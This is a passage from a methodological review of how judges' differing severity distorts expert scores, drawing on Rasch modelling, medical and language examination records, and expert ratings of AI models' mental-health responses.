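Law is Model B's worst domain if the three judges are equally strict, but its best if the lawyer is 0.6 points stricter than the other two.

The result also holds for the many-facet Rasch model, where c is in logits. The log-odds of each step up the scale depend on quality minus severity, so c cancels and the probability of every score stays the same, not just the average score. No statistical method can distinguish between the explanations from these scores alone, because the observed scores are equally likely under each one.

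Even a connected panel has one undetermined constant, which analysts fix by choosing a zero point. MacKay and colleagues show that each unconnected group has its own constant. Three judges who each score a different domain therefore have three constants, and setting the panel's average severity to 0 fixes only one. The differences between the domains, which the evaluator wanted to measure, depend on the other two.

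Similar scores in two domains can be just as misleading. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, discuss practical medical exams held at several sites, where examiners see only the students at their own site. A site with able students and strict examiners could produce much the same scores as one with weaker students and lenient examiners. This is plausible because examiners seem to base their standards on the performances they usually see. Common reliability statistics can't detect the problem. According to Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, researchers rarely examine such differences between groups of examiners for that reason.

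### What Rasch software reports

The Facets program checks for this problem by sorting judges and outputs into subsets connected by shared scores. It would find three subsets in the table above. It still prints a full set of estimates, but according to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, the position of one subset relative to another is only "one of the infinite number of different possible solutions, all equally likely". Comparisons within a subset remain valid. The missing connections between subsets don't change the standard errors or fit statistics, so all three judges could have a perfect infit even if the gaps between domains were arbitrary.

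In an example from Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, two judges score Anne, Betty and Chris, and two other judges score David, Edward, Fred and George. Betty has the highest average in the first group, 6.3, and George has the highest in the second, 5.3. Betty may be more able than George, or her judges may have been more lenient. If we assume that the two pairs of judges are equally strict, the one-point gap remains. If we assume instead that the two groups of examinees are equally able, Betty's judges were about 0.4 points more lenient, and the gap shrinks to about 0.6.

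Other programs make similar checks. Winsteps warns that "Measures may not be comparable across subsets" (Linacre, *Table 0.4 Subset details*). The R function *subset_connectivity_report* lists the subsets and the weak points in the connections.

However, whether a warning appears depends on how the analyst sets up the data. If the analyst enters "Model A" and "Model B" as the things being scored, instead of their individual outputs, all three judges seem to have scored the same two things. The software then treats the design as connected and gives no warning. It reports the lawyer as the strictest judge, because this setup assumes that each model is equally good in every domain.

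Adding the domain as another facet brings the ambiguity back, since each judge appears in only one domain. Winsteps gives the example of a student called John in an analysis with a facet for gender, where the software can't separate the part of John's ability that is due to John himself from the part due to his being male. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had a related problem with their news summaries. They tried adding a facet for the AI model that wrote each summary, but could not estimate that version of the statistical model.

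### Why more outputs do not help

The previous section used variances of 0.50 for outputs, 0.08 for judges and 0.42 for the remainder. Suppose one judge scores n of a model's outputs in a domain. These outputs are only a sample of the work the model could do there, so differences between them also add error to the domain average:

error variance = 0.08 + (0.50 + 0.42) / n

| Outputs scored | Variance from the judge | Variance from everything else | Judge's share | Standard error |
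|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.092 | 47% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.0092 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 99% | 0.28 |

With 100 outputs, about 90% of the error variance comes from the judge. Scoring another 900 outputs would barely change the standard error, but dividing the original 100 among five lawyers would cut it to 0.16.

The usual margin of error is calculated from the spread of the 100 scores, which contains no information about how other judges would have scored. That margin is about ±0.19. Including the variation between judges raises it to about ±0.59.

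A comparison between two domains depends on the severity of both judges. The difference in severity between two randomly chosen judges has a standard deviation of √(0.08 + 0.08) = 0.4 points. If severities follow a normal distribution, about 13% of pairs would differ by 0.6 points or more, enough to produce the whole gap between medicine and law. The variance of 0.08 used here has to come from another study in which judges scored the same outputs.

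A judge's share of the error can be even larger in real examinations. Yeates and McCray based their simulations on a medical examination at Keele University, scored from 6 to 27. The examiners' severity had a standard deviation of 1.40 points, compared with 1.13 for the students' overall ability. These figures imply that if one examiner scored 100 students on one task, about 95% of the error variance in the average score would come from the examiner.

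### Comparing two models in one domain

The same judge scored both models in each domain, so a constant severity cancels when we subtract one model's score from the other's:

(quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity) = quality of A − quality of B

Model A therefore leads by 0.3 points in medicine, 0.1 in law and 0.4 in tutoring, however strict the judges are. Their strictness also doesn't affect its 0.27-point lead in the overall average, provided that both models were scored in all three domains. If Model B had not been scored in law, its average would have been 3.70 instead of 3.60, just because law had the lowest scores.

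Scoring more outputs does make these comparisons more precise. With 100 outputs per model and the variances above, the difference between the two models in a domain has a standard error of 0.14. The leads in medicine and tutoring are more than twice that, but the lead in law could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 outputs per model, the standard error falls to 0.04, and a lead of 0.1 would be fairly convincing.

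Severity cancels only if it is the same for both models, and Mignemi and colleagues warn that this assumption may be unrealistic. A lawyer might take an extra 0.2 points off Model A's scores because they dislike its long introductions. Model A's real lead in law would then be 0.3, rather than the measured 0.1. Hiding the models' names would not prevent this, because the lawyer is reacting to Model A's style. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated their judges' severity separately for each AI model and found that it varied noticeably. Some of these estimates came from small samples, so part of the variation may be noise.

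Judges may also differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose the lawyer keeps to a narrow band of scores, so that a real difference of one point appears as a quarter of a point. The lead of 0.1 in law would then represent a real lead of 0.4, the same as in tutoring. Model A would still be ahead, but we couldn't conclude that its advantage is smaller in law than in tutoring.

Correcting for differences in scale use takes more shared items than correcting for severity. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) models reviewers who each stretch and shift the true quality by their own amounts. Without random error, one shared item can reveal a shift, but it takes two to reveal the stretch as well. Suppose the physician gives two shared outputs 2 and 4, and the lawyer gives them 2 and 3. The lawyer's scale is half as wide, so a 3.5 from the lawyer corresponds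 to a 5 from the physician. The paper proves that full recovery is possible only if links of at least two shared items join the reviewers into one group that covers every item. In practice, many more shared items are needed because real judges are inconsistent.

A lenient judge also has little room at the top of the scale to give the better output a higher score. In the previous section's worked example, the expected scores for outputs of quality 0.5 and 4 logits differ by 0.74 points with the lenient judge and 1.47 with the strict one. Analysing the scores in logits can correct for this, unless a judge gives both models the top score every time, which leaves no difference to measure.

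### Shortcuts and their assumptions

A common shortcut is to standardise scores by subtracting each domain's average. In the table, Model A's scores become 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20, and Model B's become −0.15, −0.05 and −0.20. Every domain now averages 0, so the adjustment has removed any real weakness in law along with the lawyer's severity. MacKay and colleagues make the same criticism of panels that shift every assessor's scores to a common average, since one assessor may have received better work than another. When each domain has one judge, the two adjustments are identical.

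This kind of adjustment can do harm even where assessors share work. John Langford, a chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that the organisers tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Conference reviewers score only a few papers each, so their averages are also imprecise.

Standardising often includes dividing by the spread of the scores. If the analyst divides by the spread between the two models' averages, Model A gets 1 and Model B gets −1 in every domain, and a lead of 0.1 looks as large as a lead of 0.4. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses a similar method to compare four AI systems. It sets the lowest average error count in each domain to 0 and the highest to 1, then averages the results across domains. This is reasonable for an overall ranking of systems,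 which was the paper's purpose, but trivial differences in one domain can count as much as large differences in another. The results also cannot show which domain is hardest, because every domain runs from 0 to 1.

Another shortcut is to set every judge's severity to 0. This assumes that the physician, lawyer and teacher are equally strict, so all the differences between domains count as differences in quality. Setting a connected panel's average to 0 does not require that assumption.

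Facets lets the analyst make either assumption through group-anchoring, which fixes the average of a group. The analyst can fix the judges in every subset at the same average severity, or fix the outputs in every subset at the same average quality. Winsteps recommends trying both. When law is compared with medicine, the first choice puts Model A's quality in law at 3.5 and the second puts it at 4.1. The true value could fall outside this range, since the lawyer could be a full point stricter than the physician. Random assignment can justify assuming that groups of examinees are equally able, but analysts cannot randomly assign legal memos to medicine. As Linacre notes in *Connectivity Network (Subsets) Graph*, group-anchoring solves the estimation problem but does not change the network of who scored what.

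Winsteps also suggests filling in missing scores with plausible guesses, each given a very small weight, such as 0.01. Here the real scores fit every possible difference between domains equally well, so the guesses alone determine the estimated difference, however small their weight.

Bayesian models also can't determine from the scores how much of the 0.6-point gap comes from judges' severity. They divide the gap between severity and domain differences using assumptions about how much judges and domains vary. If the assumed variances are equal, the model attributes half of the gap to severity. If the assumed variance for domains is three times that for judges, it attributes only a quarter.

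### Would rankings solve the problem?

Severity distorts scores, but *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) challenges the common belief that only each judge's ranking is useful when judges' scales differ in unknown ways. Wang and Shah assume only that a judge gives higher scores to better items, so one judge's 2 may equal another's 1 while the same judge's 3 equals the other's 9.

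In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two judges each score one of two items, assigned at random. No judge sees both items, so a method based on rankings can only guess. Choosing the item with the higher score may be no better. If one judge adds a full point to every score and true quality varies by less than that, this judge's item always wins, but it is the better item only half the time. They prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case.

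But a randomized rule does. It chooses the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + w) / 2, where w grows with the gap between the scores, such as w = gap / (1 + gap). Suppose the items' true qualities are 0.8 and 0.3, Judge 1 reports them exactly, and Judge 2 adds 1 to each.

| Who scores the better item | Score of the better item | Score of the worse item | Gap | Chance of choosing correctly |
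|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Judge 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 80% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right about 57% of the time. It works because the gap is larger when the lenient judge has the better item. Wang and Shah prove that the rule is right more than half the time, whatever the judges' scales. They also extend it to larger groups of judges, where comparing means or medians can still do no better than guessing. They extend it to rankings of many items too, where methods that use the scores always beat those that use only the ranking.

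The rule's advantage over guessing can be very small. In a simulation where one judge added a full point, the rule made about 9% fewer errors, so it was right about 55% of the time. When both judges reported the true quality, it made about 25% fewer errors, but choosing the higher score would have been right every time.

The proof requires judges to be assigned to items at random, so the result does not solve the problem of one judge per domain, where a lawyer always scores the legal work. If Judge 2 always scored the worse item in the example, the rule would be right only 33% of the time, worse than guessing. Even with random assignment, the rule only chooses which item is better, without estimating by how much.

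Ranking removes a judge's severity from comparisons within a domain, because the lawyer can rank Model A's memo above Model B's without deciding what deserves a 4. Ranking can also be faster. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reviewing conference papers, sorting ten short summaries takes about an hour and scoring one takes about 15 minutes. In the same total time, a paper could therefore appear in twenty sorted lists or receive eight scores. But if the lawyer ranks only legal work, the rankings can't show whether it is better or worse than the medical work.

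Predictions that rank outputs correctly have the same limit. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* reports correlations of about 0.49 to 0.60 between AI-based predictions and expert ratings when the method is transferred across three domains. A constant gap does not affect a correlation, so these figures would be the same if the experts in one domain were a point stricter. The paper accordingly says that its method ranks sessions and would need recalibration before it could report levels on the rating scale.

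## Records of medical and essay examinations

Examination boards keep records of which examiner marked which candidate, often for thousands of candidates. These records are the largest source of evidence on how much judges differ in severity. Medical examinations are the closest parallel to expert scoring of AI outputs, because the examiners are practising professionals who judge open-ended work in their own field. Doctors have long called strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves.

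*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) retells an early case, from 1974, of an examiner known only as Examiner X. In ten sittings of the clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, 2,269 candidates each saw two examiners, who agreed on a mark. Examiner X saw 367 of the candidates, alongside ten different colleagues. Of those 367, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of the rest. At the higher rate, about 72 more of X's candidates would have passed.

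The gap is about seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But attributing the gap to Examiner X assumes that candidates came to X more or less at random. The agreed marks can't confirm this, because they don't show what each examiner would have given alone.

### Two examiners watching one candidate

The Colleges redesigned the examination in 2001 and named it PACES. Each candidate visits five stations of 20 minutes, where they examine patients, take a medical history and handle a difficult conversation. Two of the stations have two parts, which makes seven tasks. Two examiners watch each task and mark it without conferring. They choose between Clear Fail (1), Fail (2), Pass (3) and Clear Pass (4). A candidate therefore gets 14 marks from ten examiners, and needs 41 of the 56 points to pass.

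Both examiners see the same candidate, patient and conversation, so a consistent gap between their marks must come from the examiners. McManus and colleagues analysed the first nine sittings, which included 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks. They used the many-facet Rasch model to put candidates, examiners and tasks on one scale.

| | Standard deviation (logits) | Share of systematic variance |
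|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 0.87 | 87% |
| Examiners | 0.33 | 12% |
| Tasks (which the paper calls stations) | 0.10 | 1% |

Severity roughly followed a normal distribution, so most examiners were neither especially strict nor especially lenient. An examiner two standard deviations stricter than average would have a severity of 0.66 logits, enough to cut the pass rate in the earlier worked example from about 67% to 45%.

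"Systematic" variance excludes random inconsistency and cases where an examiner was unusually harsh on one candidate or one task, so the 12% is not a share of all the variation in the marks. It includes some estimation error, but correcting for that only lowers it to about 11%.

Adjusting the marks for severity would have moved 263 candidates (2.6%) from fail to pass and 156 (1.5%) from pass to fail, raising the pass rate from 46.6% to 47.6%. By comparison, adjustment changed the level of about one in six candidates in the German writing examination that Eckes analysed for the Council of Europe.

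PACES results changed less, partly because each candidate saw ten examiners instead of two. If the examiners' severities are independent, the average severity a candidate meets has a standard deviation of about 0.11 logits, compared with 0.33 if a single examiner had given all 14 marks.

Ordinary measurement error mattered more than severity for most candidates. Someone who scored exactly 41 had a 95% range of about 35 to 47.

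### How stable severity is, and how fragile the links are

Measuring one examiner's severity precisely takes many candidates. The standard error of the estimate was about 0.19 logits after 50 candidates, 0.13 after 100 and 0.09 after 200. The median examiner had seen 96. An examiner who seemed one standard deviation stricter than average after 50 candidates might well have been average.

McManus and colleagues split the nine sittings into an earlier and a later period to find out whether examiners' severity lasts. They estimated each examiner's severity separately for each period, using different candidates and different pairings.

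| Candidates seen in total | Examiners | Correlation between periods |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or more | 157 | 0.60 |
| 100 to 199 | 393 | 0.53 |
| 50 to 99 | 152 | 0.41 |
| Fewer than 50 | 47 | 0.13 |

When the periods were at least a year apart, the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.47. McManus and colleagues conclude that severity is stable within the limits of measurement, which may slightly overstate the stability. The estimates had reliabilities of 0.63 and 0.61, so perfectly stable severity should have produced a correlation of about 0.62. Examiners probably kept much, but not all, of their severity from one year to the next.

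This analysis would have been impossible if examiners had always worked with the same colleagues. Examiners at one centre may never work with those at another, and the centres remain unconnected until someone travels between them. All nine sittings together formed a connected design, as did each of the three sets of three sittings that the researchers tried. The first and ninth sittings were also connected as a pair, but the eighth and ninth split into 19 unconnected groups. An analysis of a single task's marks from all nine sittings also failed.

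Thousands of marks can therefore depend on a few links. For example, only 103 of the 1,259 examiners worked both inside and outside the UK.

### Adjusting marks or pairing examiners

McManus and colleagues were cautious about adjusting marks. The board could not estimate an examiner's severity from a single sitting, so it would have to correct current marks using the examiner's past marks. This works only if the examiner's severity hasn't changed. The board therefore should not tell strict examiners that they are strict, because they might try to compensate, and a correction based on their old marks would then be wrong.

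The researchers preferred the idea of pairing strict examiners with lenient ones, so that the two tendencies would roughly cancel out and the raw marks could be used unadjusted. Raw marks are easier to justify to a candidate than marks that a statistical model has changed. They were unsure whether examiners could be paired this way in a real examination.

Pairing and adjustment need the same estimates of severity, and both assume that severity stays the same. Bad estimates do less harm in pairing. If they were pure noise, pairing by severity would be no worse than pairing at random, but adjusting the marks would add error.

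*Influence of pairing in examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (Sciberras, Klimek and colleagues, 2024) analysed the marks that 325 examiners gave 2,905 candidates in a European anaesthesia examination from 2021 to 2023. Each candidate takes four oral examinations, and two examiners mark each one independently. The board usually pairs examiners at random, but puts new examiners with experienced ones. Across 1,424 different pairs, the two examiners' marks were usually close, and their totals differed by more than two points in only 3.2% of cases.

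Sciberras and colleagues conclude that pairing effectively neutralises individual bias, since the average severity across all pairs was close to zero. That doesn't follow, because strict and lenient pairs can cancel out in the average while still treating their candidates differently. Of the pairs, 35.6% had two strict examiners, 19.4% had two lenient ones, and only 44.9% had one of each. Random pairing reduces the spread of severity by about 30%, and a candidate who meets eight examiners benefits further from averaging. But a board that wants strict and lenient examiners to offset each other has to match them deliberately.

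Some medical schools ask the two examiners to agree on one mark instead. Faherty, Counihan and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, had 12 doctors mark three videos of acted student performances, one weak, one average and one good. The doctors marked alone, then watched again in pairs and agreed on a mark. For the average performance, individual marks spanned 24 percentage points and agreed marks spanned 12. Two of the 12 doctors had failed this student, but none of the six pairs did.

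The weak performance averaged 29% when doctors marked alone and 34% after discussion, so the agreed marks were not simply the midpoint of the two opinions. More extroverted doctors also moved less from their original marks (a correlation of −0.81), so the more assertive partner may have more influence on the result. This is only suggestive, because the study used 12 doctors and three videos that they had already seen once. A more certain practical drawback is that a board that records only the agreed mark loses the evidence of who was stricter, as with Examiner X.

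When examiners are scarce, there is a reasonable argument for using one per station instead of a pair and running more stations. Generalisability theory often supports this because each extra task reveals more about the candidate than a second opinion on the same task. McManus and colleagues reply that examiners may be more careful when a colleague is marking beside them. They add that they could not have done their analysis with single examiners, and that severity might grow if nobody could measure it.

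### Why the percentages differ so much

In PACES, examiners accounted for 12% of systematic variance. Other studies report much larger figures. According to Faherty and colleagues, Harasym and colleagues (2008) found that examiner severity explained 44% of the variance in communication skills scores, while students' ability explained 10.3%. *Exploration of a possible relationship between examiner stringency and personality factors* (Finn, Cantillon and Flaherty, 2014) cites a workplace assessment of medical students in which examiner severity explained 29% of the variance.

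Dividing the variance between examiners by the variance between candidates makes examinations easier to compare. Yeates and McCray based their simulations on the Keele University figures in the table.

| Examination | Examiner variance divided by candidate variance |
|---|---|
| PACES | 0.14 |
| European anaesthesia diploma | 0.14 |
| Keele University medical examination | 1.5 |
| Harasym's communication scores | 4.3 |

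Examiners accounted for almost exactly the same share of the variance in the anaesthesia diploma as in PACES. Sciberras and colleagues report a share of about 26%, but they seem to have compared standard deviations, which were 0.42 for examiners and 1.13 for candidates. Squaring these to get variances gives an examiner share of 12%.

Faherty and colleagues attribute 87.1% of the variance in marks to examiners, but the labels in their analysis may have been switched. Their three videos received average marks of 29%, 46% and 76%, and their intraclass correlation of 0.887 implies that about 89% of the variance came from differences between the performances.

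Real differences remain after these corrections, probably in large part because the spread of candidates varies. Like the intraclass correlation, a share of variance depends on how much the candidates differ. PACES candidates ranged widely, from −4.04 to 5.10 logits. If they had been half as varied, the same examiners would have accounted for 35% of systematic variance instead of 12%, and if they had been a third as varied, 54%. Students who have just taken the same course in communication skills may differ little, so even modest differences in examiners' severity could dominate their scores. The same could happen when experts compare leading AI models of similar quality.

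Studies also calculate the judges' share of variance differently. The 12% for PACES is a share of systematic variance only, whereas Harasym's 44% and 10.3% leave almost half of the variance to other sources. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, cites a review of 79 studies that attributed an average of 37% of variance to judges. That figure includes disagreements about particular people as well as general severity. It rose to 49% for qualities that judges had to infer, such as overall achievement.

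The skill being tested may matter, but the PACES results offer little evidence that communication skills are unusually hard to mark consistently. Examiners varied slightly more on the communication tasks than on two physical examination tasks, with standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.67 logits respectively. Candidates also varied more on the communication tasks (1.83 compared with 1.43), so examiners accounted for no larger a share of the variation.

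The number of stations affects how much severity matters for the final result. Suppose six different examiners each mark a student at one station, with variances in the proportions Harasym found. Averaging their marks divides the examiner variance of 44 by six, to about 7, while the variance from real differences between students is 10. Severity would still have a large effect on who passed. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) reports that removing severity from communication scores in a six-station examination moved 11% of candidates across the pass mark. In PACES, with ten examiners per candidate, the figure was 4%.

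### Why some examiners are stricter

In these records, severity had surprisingly little connection with an examiner's sex, age or ethnicity. McManus and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, and no relationship with age. Examiners from ethnic minorities were stricter by about 0.09 logits, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 0.33. The researchers had no explanation for this difference.

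Experienced examiners tend to be slightly stricter. In PACES, the correlation between severity and the number of candidates seen was 0.08, so experience explained less than 1% of the differences in severity. In the anaesthesia diploma it explained 1.8%. Examiners may become stricter with practice, or strict people may volunteer more often. Chong and colleagues suggest that examiners may compare candidates with themselves and so expect more as their own skills improve.

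The evidence that personality explains why some examiners are consistently strict or lenient is weak. Finn and colleagues had 12 examiners with no training for the task mark videos of the same six students at five stations. The examiners differed greatly, even on hand-washing, where one gave a median mark of 16 out of 40 and another gave 38. Their marks were not significantly related to any of five personality traits.

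After the researchers removed one unusual examiner, marks correlated with examiners' neuroticism (0.73) and openness to experience (−0.66). They interpret this as neurotic examiners being stricter, but they describe correlating personality with the marks themselves, and in that case a positive correlation would suggest leniency. Faherty and colleagues did not find the same associations in their own study. For now, a personality test is not a sensible way to predict which examiners will be strict.

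Studies of how examiners reach a judgement may be more useful. Faherty and colleagues summarise three explanations that Yeates and colleagues proposed in 2013:

- Examiners notice different things. One physician may care most about a missed symptom, and another about a brusque manner.
- Examiners are unsure what counts as competent, and each has a different idea of it.
- Examiners form an overall impression in their own words, then have to turn it into a number.

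The second explanation helps account for the contrast effect, in which an examiner's standard shifts with the performances they have just seen. Chong and colleagues report that examiners who have recently watched good candidates give a borderline candidate lower marks than examiners who have recently watched poor candidates. Examiners are largely unaware that they do this.

The contrast effect is a particular problem when judges work in separate domains. A lawyer who reads mostly excellent memos may score an ordinary one too harshly, and a physician who reads mostly poor answers may score an ordinary one too generously. Severity would then be partly a result of the domain, and replacing the lawyer with another who read the same memos might not remove it.

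Examiners' severity can also change within a day. In one study that Chong and colleagues cite, the last students to reach a station scored 3.27% lower than the first, and two who failed would probably have passed in the morning. Other evidence suggests the opposite effect, that tired examiners miss errors and give higher marks. Examiners are more generous to students they know and tend to follow the most senior person in the room.

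### Essays

Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott carried out the best-known early studies of essay marking in 1912 and 1913. They sent copies of the same school examination papers to many teachers. In the geometry study, 116 teachers marked one paper, and their marks ran from below 30 to above 90 out of 100, although geometry had seemed a subject where teachers ought to agree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) recounts that Starch and Elliott blamed the variation on the examiner and the method of examination, not on the subject.

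These results are strong evidence that teachers disagree. They are often taken as proof that some teachers are much stricter than others, but a teacher's mark on a single geometry paper reveals little about their severity. A mark of 40 could come from someone who always marks low, someone who marks erratically, or someone who objected to one step in one proof. Telling these apart requires each teacher to mark several papers that others have also marked.

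In a 1994 study, George Engelhard applied the many-facet Rasch model to the scores that 15 trained judges gave 264 compositions from a Georgia state writing test for eighth-grade pupils. The judges differed significantly in severity. Two of them also showed a halo effect, and about 80% of all scores fell in the two middle categories of the scale.

Eckes found large differences among specialists too. In April 2002, 29 experienced teachers of German scored essays by 1,359 people taking the German language test for foreign university applicants. Two judges scored each essay on three criteria. All the judges had met strict selection requirements, and the test's organisers trained them and monitored their scoring. Their severity still varied by 4.26 logits, about a third of the range between the examinees. The 31 judges who scored the speaking section also differed substantially in severity.

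The judges were fairly consistent across examinees but much less consistent across criteria. A judge might be strict on language and lenient on how well the writer covered the topic. As a group, they did not favour men or women.

The judges at the sitting six months earlier, which Eckes analysed for the Council of Europe, varied in severity by a similar amount. For a typical essay, the most lenient judge's expected score was 1.23 points higher than the strictest judge's. Each level of the test is one point wide, so an applicant could be placed a whole level lower because of which judge scored the essay. German universities use these levels to decide on admission.

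### Where differences in severity are small

Other marking operations report much smaller differences. In 1922, a letter in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* praised an examining board whose readers shared the same instructions and worked together for several days "under the eyes of vigilant chiefs". The board had a second reader for papers near the pass mark, and the reliability of its marking in at least one subject reassured the letter writer.

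*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) examines 1,329 judges at a scoring company who scored short written answers by American schoolchildren from 0 to 2. Before starting, judges had to match the experts' scores on at least seven of ten answers. The company then mixed in answers that experts had already scored, without telling the judges which ones they were, and this produced 644,670 comparisons. The judges' scores differed from the experts' by only 0.15 points on average, and differences between judges explained little of the variation in accuracy.

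The study measured accuracy rather than severity, so a score a point too high counted the same as one a point too low. Still, a judge's average severity can't be larger than their average error, so the typical judge was at most about 0.15 points stricter or more lenient than the experts, on a scale with a range of two points. Judges' results on the qualifying test predicted their accuracy, but their experience and education did not.

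Eckes (2020, in *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*) found even smaller differences in the listening section of the German test. Nine trained judges and an expert marked answers of a few words as right or wrong, using a list of accepted answers. All ten marked the same 200 examinees on 15 questions. Severity had a standard deviation of 0.09 logits, compared with 1.35 for the examinees' ability. The strictest judge accepted 52% of answers and the most lenient accepted 57%. The nine judges agreed with the expert on 92.8% of answers.

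The task probably explains these results better than training and monitoring do. The judges of the German essays also had training and monitoring, but their severities ranged over more than four logits, compared with 0.28 for the listening judges. A three-word answer leaves much less room for interpretation than an essay, especially when judges have a list to check it against. The American study also excluded full essays.

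Even on the listening test, judges differed widely on one question. One judge accepted 92 of 196 answers and another accepted 144, although their overall severities were nearly the same. This difference almost disappears when scores are averaged over fifteen questions.

For AI evaluations, this suggests that one judge may be enough when the rubric settles each decision and the decisions are narrow, such as whether a memo cites a particular statute. It is much riskier to rely on one judge's opinion of whether the memo is persuasive.

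### What an unpaired record can show

Records in which several examiners marked the same work can show how much examiners differ, whether the differences last and how many results they change. They are less informative about causes, such as examiners' experience, because experience was not randomly assigned. They also can't show whether a strict examiner has the wrong standard.

A record can't show which judges are strict unless they graded some of the same work. Two judges from the German examination of October 2001 are an example. The raw average is the average score each judge gave, and the adjusted average is what the judge would be expected to give if all the judges had graded equally good essays.

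| | Raw average | Adjusted average | Severity (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 10 | 3.48 | 3.94 | −1.02 |
| Judge 15 | 3.58 | 3.32 | 1.21 |

Judge 15 was more than two logits stricter than the other judge, but looked slightly more lenient on raw averages because Judge 15 had received better essays. Eckes could work this out only because other judges had scored some of the same essays. If each essay had gone to one judge, readers would have had only the raw averages and would have wrongly concluded that Judge 15 was the more lenient of the two.

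Random allocation can partly make up for missing links. If a board assigns essays at random and each judge gets several hundred, the sets should be about equally good, so a large gap between judges' average scores probably reflects a difference in severity. The case against Examiner X relied on this reasoning, but it doesn't work for an evaluation divided by profession.

Adding a second judge within each domain helps less than it might seem, because two judges can agree closely when both are strict. In the same German examination, the two strictest of the 18 judges shared 20 essays. They gave the same level to 60% of them, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84. Only one of the 14 pairs that Eckes compared gave identical levels more often. If the two strictest judges had been the whole panel, their agreement would have looked like a sign of accurate scoring.

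## Expert ratings of AI responses

Studies of expert-scored AI responses are much smaller than examination records, and few publish each judge's average. Results vary widely among those that do. Three psychiatrists who scored the same responses on a five-point scale differed by half a point or more on seven of eight criteria, while two programming specialists hardly differed. Two other detailed analyses used judges with no expertise in what they scored, so their results may not carry over to physicians or lawyers.

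### Three psychiatrists, 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Kiana Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary people with mental-health problems. The messages covered risks such as an AI supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or encouraging someone to keep using drugs. They varied in how serious the problem was and how directly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for 360 responses in total.

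Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, practising on other examples and discussing where they differed. Each then scored all 360 responses (a crossed design), working alone and without knowing which model had written them. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

| Criterion | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
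|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| How serious any harm could be | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| How likely any harm is | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| All eight | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

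The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single judge ran from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening.

The boundaries criterion covers whether a response makes clear what an AI can and can't do, and when the user needs professional help. Judges A and C differed by 1.69 points on it. Judge C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), including 163 of the 170 that Judge A gave a 4.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about dangerous topics. Their scores for responses about suicidal thoughts were 0.60 points from the three-judge average, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit disorder. The difference is modest, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.26, but unwelcome because the responses about suicide matter most.

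### Which end of the harm scale is bad?

The paper is inconsistent about which end of its two harm scales means more harm. In the rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm on one scale and, on the other, no harmful content for anyone to act on. But in the results, Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores mean more potential harm. They conclude that Judge C saw the responses as more dangerous and less helpful than the other judges did.

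The rubric is almost certainly right that higher scores on harm are better. The psychiatrists had its descriptions on screen as they scored. All three averaged about 4 or more on harm, and if high scores meant serious harm, they would have rated the responses as both dangerous and largely correct. The overall averages also combine the harm scores, without reversing them, with scores on the other six criteria, which makes sense only if a 5 is good on every criterion.

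Judge C was the strictest of the three on quality and the most lenient on harm. On the six quality criteria, Judges A, B and C averaged 4.14, 3.70 and 3.27. The gap between Judges A and C was 0.88 points on these criteria, compared with 0.55 overall. Judge B's overall scores were close to Judge C's, but Judge B was midway between the other two on quality and the strictest on harm.

Correcting for a single severity per judge would therefore make some disagreements worse. To make the overall averages match, an analyst would subtract 0.32 points from Judge A's scores and add 0.10 to Judge B's and 0.22 to Judge C's. The gap between A and C on boundaries would shrink only from 1.69 to 1.14. On harm, the gap between the highest and lowest judge would grow from 0.8 to 1.0, because the correction would raise the scores of Judge C, who was already the most lenient on that criterion. Severity has to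 be estimated separately for each criterion here, which requires more shared outputs.

### What the negative alpha means

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as structured disagreement, in which one judge scored high when the others scored low. A reader could easily take this to mean that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders.

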